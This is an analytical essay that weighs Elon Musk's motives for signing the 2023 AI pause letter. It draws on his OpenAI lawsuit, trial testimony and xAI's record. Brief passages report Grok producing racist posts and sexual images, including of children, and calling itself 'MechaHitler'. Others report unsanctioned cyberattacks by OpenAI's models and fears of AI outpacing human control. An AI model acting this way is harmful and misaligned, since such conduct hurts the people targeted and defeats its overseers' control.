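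In its later counterclaims, OpenAI said that in 2017 all the founders agreed on the need for a for-profit company, but that Musk demanded to be its chief executive, hold most of the shares and control the board, at least at first. According to OpenAI, he said he needed the larger stake because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned him against creating an "AGI dictatorship". Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. Around the time he left, he put the chance that OpenAI would stay relevant without dramatic changes at zero, adding "Not 1%". OpenAI's lawyers argued that everything he did afterward stemmed from this, because he had declared the laboratory doomed and could not bear to watch it succeed without him.

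That is a believable account of wounded pride, and it explains why Musk was so much angrier at OpenAI than at Google. It is less useful for telling resentment from principle, because someone with no grudge could make Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become closed, profit-seeking and dependent on Microsoft. He had also worried about AI before OpenAI was founded.

The people who knew the quarrel best did not think resentment was Musk's only motive. Albergotti thought the quarrel had little to do with OpenAI's for-profit status and more to do with ego, power and Musk's "genuine desire to safely usher in the era of artificial intelligence". He suspected Musk might believe that no one else could do it. Altman, the target of the attacks, called Musk a jerk in an interview with Kara Swisher and rejected most of his claims about Microsoft, but also said, "I think he does really care", as Prakash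 reported. That month, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said Musk was "really stressed about AGI safety" and that, while there were surely other motivations, "that's definitely one of them".

Altman defended Musk's sincerity in March 2023, when he had little to gain from doing so, and his opinion therefore deserves some weight. The defense did partly serve his interests, since he told Fridman that he and Musk agreed on how bad the downside of AGI could be, and OpenAI had presented itself from the start as the laboratory that took that danger seriously. Two years later, when the companies were in court, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Musk wanted the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk".

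### "Woke" AI

The political reading of Musk's motives came more from reporters, who inferred it from his posts, than from any critic who argued it at length. On this reading, TruthGPT was a response to a chatbot that sounded liberal, and extinction was at most a secondary concern. Reporters at The Information had inferred this in February, and Inquirer's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* repeated a report from The Register that Musk wanted a chatbot that was "less restrictive and politically correct".

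Critics of Musk's motives could point to more than his December 2022 warning about "woke" AI. In February 2023 a Twitter user asked ChatGPT whether someone should say a racial slur if nobody was nearby and it would stop a bomb from killing people. ChatGPT answered that using a slur was morally unacceptable in any situation, and Musk replied, "Concerning." When Grok arrived that November, he advertised its willingness to answer "spicy questions" that other systems refuse. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) set this boast beside his talk of civilizational risk. A company worried chiefly about extinction would not obviously advertise fewer refusals.

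Musk replied that the danger is a machine trained to lie, which makes the two complaints the same. His HAL 9000 example did not prove this, but the slur question is a better example. A system that will let people die before it breaks a rule about language has its priorities badly wrong, and safety researchers fear exactly that in more powerful systems. Musk could have found the answer both politically irritating and frightening. The complaint about bias also had some basis. When Fridman asked whether GPT was too woke, Altman said he barely knew what the word meant any more, but conceded that the system had been too biased. He added that the whole world would never agree that any version was unbiased, and that the best solution was to give users more control.

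The political motive may explain much about the product Musk built, but it does not explain why he signed FLI's letter. The letter did not mention political correctness, and a pause would not have made ChatGPT less liberal. Igor Babuschkin, whom Musk was recruiting to lead the work, had also denied in February that the aim was a chatbot with fewer restrictions.

### The letter's critics and Musk's record

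Some of the angriest objections came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper, criticised large language models for their environmental impact and built-in biases. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded on 31 March through DAIR, an AI ethics institute. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI were already happening and came from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

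The four women agreed with some of FLI's proposals and had themselves recommended watermarks for synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas. They also called FLI a longtermist organisation. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future, who may be very numerous, should weigh heavily in decisions now. The women argued that FLI had treated more powerful AI as something to which society must adapt, and so had hidden the fact that companies were choosing to build it for profit. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted their statement that the current race "is not a preordained path". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

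Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, argued in her research that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and so could worsen threats to human survival without reaching human-level intelligence. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described a wider camp that considered ChatGPT little more than a very good auto-complete and nowhere near AGI. The argument about present harms never depended on that judgement, which has become harder to defend as models have improved.

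FLI denied that anyone had to choose between addressing AI's current harms and its future risks. It said it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and had supported the European Union's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. In response to the charge of hype, it acknowledged that it might be wrong about AGI but said that no law of nature ruled it out. It also gave examples of dangers that did not require superintelligence, such as researchers using a drug-discovery model to generate designs for biochemical weapons. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a researcher for one sentence did not imply that she endorsed the whole letter. Dan Hendrycks, whom the letter also cited and who had not yet been publicly identified as an adviser to xAI, stood by the letter and said it was sensible to consider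 unlikely events with devastating consequences.

Not all the signatories shared the fear that the researchers criticized, and one of them, Gary Marcus, had a concern close to the researchers' own. In an Associated Press report carried by GBH (2023), he said he was less worried about machines improving themselves beyond human control than about "mediocre AI" that criminals and terrorists could use to deceive people.

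These criticisms concerned FLI's letter and would have applied even if Musk had not signed it. The objections to Musk himself concerned his companies. James Grimmelmann, who teaches digital and information law at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that it was "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign when Tesla had resisted taking responsibility for faulty AI in its self-driving cars. Mind Matters' *The Irony in Musk's AI Distrust* (2023) summarised a Slate article that similarly argued that warnings about language models distracted people from more dangerous inventions such as the self-driving car.

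This complaint had a basis in real crashes. Quartz reported that the US government had opened a formal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in 2021 over collisions with parked emergency vehicles. Since 2016, the government had sent investigators to 35 Tesla crashes that might have involved partially automated driving, and at least 17 people had died in those crashes. Tesla says that neither Autopilot nor its more advanced "Full Self-Driving" system can drive the car itself, and that drivers must be ready to take over at any time.

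Dori-Hacohen found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about misinformation, given reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter since he bought the company. Twitter was also about to charge for access to its research data, and she said the change had already affected her lab's work on the subject. Musk and Twitter did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Grimmelmann himself thought that a hypocrite could still be right. He began the same comment by saying that "a pause is a good idea", then criticised FLI for being vague and for not taking the regulatory problems seriously. Motive matters more when listeners have only the speaker's judgement to go on, and Musk put no figure on the risk in the Carlson interview. But nobody had to rely on him, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had helped FLI to prepare the letter, and anyone could assess their reasons without forming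 a view on Tesla.

### Which readings fit together

Musk could have been moved by both rivalry and resentment, since feeling that OpenAI was taken from him would give him an extra reason to want to beat it. Either motive could also coexist with real fear of AI. If he believed that AI might end civilization and that he would handle it more safely than Altman, he would have wanted OpenAI to slow down and his own company to catch up. His behaviour would then have been self-interested and, to him, responsible. Albergotti suggests something similar, that Musk saw himself as the only person for the job.

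Critics who saw a political motive could be right even if Musk sincerely feared AI, unless they meant that his talk of extinction was a cover for a culture-war product. Their milder claim is about how much each concern mattered to him, and he could have had both. The researchers questioned whether the danger was real and near, which is a separate issue from his sincerity because people can sincerely fear something they have exaggerated. OpenAI came closest to calling him insincere, but its lawyers' phrase "feigning concern" referred to his request for documents, not his fear of AI.

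Tesla's record is also compatible with a fear of superintelligence, because that danger is very different from a car hitting a parked fire engine. Tesla's record is harder to reconcile with Musk's case for regulation. He argued that engineers build safer products when they have to justify their designs to an outsider, but Grimmelmann complained that Tesla had fought hard to avoid being held to account.

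## What court evidence and later conduct show about his motives

In 2023, people had to judge Musk's motives from his public statements and the timing of his AI company's founding. His 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI later made private messages public and led to his testimony under oath. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business with Microsoft's money. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he sought up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

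Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026, when the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The statute of limitations gave him two to three years to bring his claims, so the verdict depended on when he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. The jurors did not have to decide whether he had been honest about AI in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had also told both sides not to discuss AI's threat to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). She remarked to Musk's lawyers that, despite those risks, he was creating a company "in the exact same space", but she was not ruling on his motives.

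The verdict has some bearing on the theory that Musk resented OpenAI's success. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he did nothing until he saw OpenAI succeed as a competitor to xAI. If the jury was right about the dates, any case he had was already old when he sued, which fits the lawyers' argument. But he had complained publicly about OpenAI since at least 2020, and people often complain for years before they go to court.

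### What he said in private

Musk would have had less reason to express his fear of AI in private if he had invented it for the public. The best evidence on this is a text exchange with Altman on 18 February 2023, the day after Musk publicly called OpenAI a "maximum-profit company". The exchange became a court exhibit, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *2023 email* (2026) quoted it in January 2026. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) has a longer version.

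Altman recalled to Musk an old television interview in which Musk had said how hard it was to be attacked by people he considered heroes. "You're my hero and that's what it feels like when you attack openai," he wrote. He admitted that OpenAI had got some things wrong, but said it had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to control AGI alone. He also doubted that OpenAI would have existed without Musk. Musk replied with an apology for being hurtful, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake."

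Altman agreed about the stakes and asked what OpenAI should do differently. He added that it was not clear to him "how the attacks on twitter help the fate of civilization". The published exchange ends without a reply from Musk to either point.

Musk was therefore talking about the fate of civilization in private a month before the pause letter and two months before Fox broadcast the Carlson interview. That counts against the crudest version of the charge, that he made up the danger for an audience. It is weaker evidence of his motives, because he was defending his attacks on Altman to Altman himself and had reason to present those motives as noble. He was probably also recruiting for a rival by then. Nine days later The Information reported that he had been approaching researchers for weeks, and he did not mention this to Altman in the published texts.

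In the same conversation, Altman said, presumably in answer to a complaint from Musk, that he had checked on OpenAI's recruiting from Tesla. He had found that OpenAI was doing very little of it for its size, and he would make sure it did not hurt Tesla. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI". Savitt suggested that Musk had been trying to hire OpenAI's researchers in 2017, when he owed a duty to OpenAI as a board member. According to Bloomberg, Musk answered, "I believe it's a free world."

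The exhibits also affect how much weight to give Altman's view of Musk. On 9 February 2023, he asked Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk at Neuralink, whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon". He was trying to placate Musk, so his public assurances in March that Musk really cared about AGI safety may have been partly diplomatic. But he also called Musk a jerk in the same period, so the assurances were not simply flattery.

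An older message is better evidence that Musk's fear was real. On 26 December 2018, he gave OpenAI no chance of staying relevant and also wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis [Hassabis, of DeepMind]." The Tech Emails Files, an online index of the exhibits, lists this message and a text in which Musk told Altman he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch".

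In a 2018 message, Musk was already describing AI as a question of both humanity's future and who was in charge. ChatGPT and xAI did not yet exist, so envy of one or a wish to promote the other cannot explain what he wrote then. But his worry about the technology and his dislike of other people controlling it appear in the same sentence, so the message does not show how much each one motivated him.

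Musk also told the jury about other private warnings. He said he met President Obama in 2015 because "I really just wanted to warn him about AI", and that he talked about AI safety so much that his brother called it "a buzzkill". Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the Obama meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk was recalling these events to support his own lawsuit, so his testimony is weaker evidence than messages written at the time.

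### The letter and the company he did not mention

Savitt also asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk said it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Savitt's question is hard to answer because xAI was already a registered company by the date on the letter.

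Musk's description of the letter was accurate, but it did not explain his silence about his own AI plans. Readers who saw Emad Mostaque's signature could look up his AI company and discount his opinion. They could not properly do the same for Musk, because the public knew only of unconfirmed reports that he was recruiting. Disclosure matters most when a letter has no legal force, because such a letter works only by persuading people, which depends partly on who signed it.

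The letter was non-binding, so Musk could hardly have counted on it to hold OpenAI back. This weakens the charge that he wanted time to catch up. But his signature is also weak evidence of sincerity, since signing did not oblige him to give anything up.

Musk's remark in Paris that he had never expected a pause sounds less like an excuse beside the views of other signatories. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly among the first to sign, and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 of these people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who ran a research and development firm, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter" would expect one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

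The signatories had other reasons for signing the letter. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Alan Winfield wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others hoped to get the public's attention. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast.

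Struckman and Kupiec questioned signatories in the spring of 2023, before Musk spoke in Paris, so the signatories were not repeating his explanation. Their answers show that a person could sign in good faith without expecting the letter to succeed, but not that Musk did so. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. Most of the people they quote were academics, who had less to gain from a delay at OpenAI than founders of AI companies did.

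Musk also differed from many other signatories in a way that counts in his favour. He had been warning about catastrophe for years, so his stated beliefs were closer to the letter's most alarming passages than theirs were. A large majority of the signatories interviewed did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

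His own accounts of the past need checking, however. He told CNBC in May 2023 that he had given OpenAI about $50 million, and in a post that year he put the figure at $100 million. Under oath, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," and added that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. The different figures are a reason to prefer documents to his memory where both exist, though they do not prove that he lied, since he had told CNBC he was unsure of the exact number.

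### Whether xAI met the standards he set for OpenAI

Musk told the jury that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it out of the hands of people trying to make money from it. Savitt then asked him about xAI, which Musk had founded as a for-profit company. Musk said that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI had that risk.

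Musk said he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a non-profit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". This is a coherent complaint about the use of charitable money, but it is separate from the argument about safety, because any danger that profit adds would exist whether or not the company began as a charity.

In 2023, Musk argued that xAI would be safer than Google and Microsoft partly because it was private and free from stock market pressure. By the time of the trial, SpaceX had bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He was giving up one of the safeguards he had cited, though he may have thought the money was worth the added risk.

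Under the for-profit plan that OpenAI's founders discussed in 2017, Musk would have filled four of the twelve board seats, and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever one each. He would also have held a majority stake, which he testified was meant to shrink quickly as investors joined. Savitt's questions, as Axios described them, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when other people were in charge. The plan supports that suggestion, since it shows that Musk could accept a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to be its most powerful owner. It does not show that he thought AI was safe. He may have believed that he was the safest person to control it, which would make his desire for power and his fear of AI hard to tell apart.

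Savitt also challenged Musk on openness. In an old email exchange, someone had suggested that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, and Musk had answered "yup". Savitt asked whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. His February 2023 attack on OpenAI for being "closed source" was therefore inconsistent with both his earlier email and xAI's later practice.

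### Grok and the engineer's lawsuit

Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, Ars Technica reported in *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, explained that his testimony about the motives of for-profit companies had made a limited set of questions permissible.

Grok had posted racist messages, created sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children, according to Axios. In 2025 it had also called itself "MechaHitler". When Savitt suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material, Musk answered that reading something racist or sexist "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". This is a fair point about training data, but it doesn't explain what Grok posted.

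Musk's plan for safe AI depended on giving a machine good values that would last, and he expected devotion to the truth to achieve this. Grok, the supposedly truth-seeking chatbot made by his company xAI, later called itself MechaHitler. This is better evidence that xAI carried out the plan badly than that Musk never believed in it, because a company can fear superintelligence and still release a badly behaved chatbot.

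Musk did not seem very interested in how the industry documents safety. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes such reports itself and calls them model cards. Axios thought he was being provocative, so he may have known what Savitt meant.

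A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, made a more direct accusation in June 2026, when he sued xAI and SpaceX in California, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, Kim joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposed safety measures and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. His lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported that he had also warned about bias in Grok.

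These are allegations, and Kim is seeking damages. He filed the suit the week of SpaceX's planned stock market debut, when it could cause the most embarrassment. He had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was xAI's safety adviser at its launch. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Kim said, however, that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba flouted Musk's directives. If that is true, Musk wanted more caution than his company practised. This part of the complaint may deserve more weight than the rest, because Kim was suing Musk's companies and had little obvious reason to make Musk look better, although showing that Ba had broken company policy could help his case. It also raises a question about Musk's priorities, since he controlled xAI and believed that AI might destroy civilization, so one would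 expect him to check whether his staff were following his safety instructions.

### Calling for a slowdown again

By 2026 xAI was struggling. In March Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. According to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*, he said at the trial that xAI had a "very small market share" and was only "technically" a competitor to OpenAI.

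He reportedly sounded much more competitive in August, when he addressed the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarised The Information's account of the speech, which relied on five anonymous insiders. In that account, Musk told the staff that xAI had "fallen behind", that Grok badly needed to catch up, and that he was not used to losing. He also said that AI would certainly become too advanced for humanity to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did.

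About four weeks later, on 12 September, Musk backed a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that day arguing that the industry must slow its improvement of AI models. Amodei feared that AI systems might improve themselves faster than companies could learn to control them (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He cited unsanctioned cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Altman publicly agreed with him, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

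Musk had done much the same in March 2023, when he set up a company to compete with OpenAI and then signed a letter asking OpenAI to wait. The competitive explanation is that a company behind its rivals benefits if the leaders slow down, and Musk had just told his staff how far behind he was.

Musk's conduct is almost as simple to explain if his fear was sincere. He had said since July 2023 that he would prefer a pause but would build AI himself if he could not have one. At a staff meeting in August, he reportedly repeated his fear of losing control and concluded that employees should work faster. Feigning concern for humanity there would have done little to impress regulators or the public, though it could have motivated employees. Building an uncontrollable AI first might still let Musk choose its initial values, which he had said earlier that year would matter most.

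Amodei's and Altman's support for a slowdown makes the competitive explanation for Musk's support less certain. Both ran companies that were ahead of xAI, so neither could have been asking for time to catch up with Musk. Support for a slowdown is therefore not a reliable sign that someone is behind. But their reasons do not show what his were, and he had more to gain from a slowdown than they did.

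Neither the letter nor the three-word post required Musk to give anything up. The competitive explanation would become much harder to defend if xAI held back a model that could have put it in the lead, or accepted a binding limit that made it lose customers.
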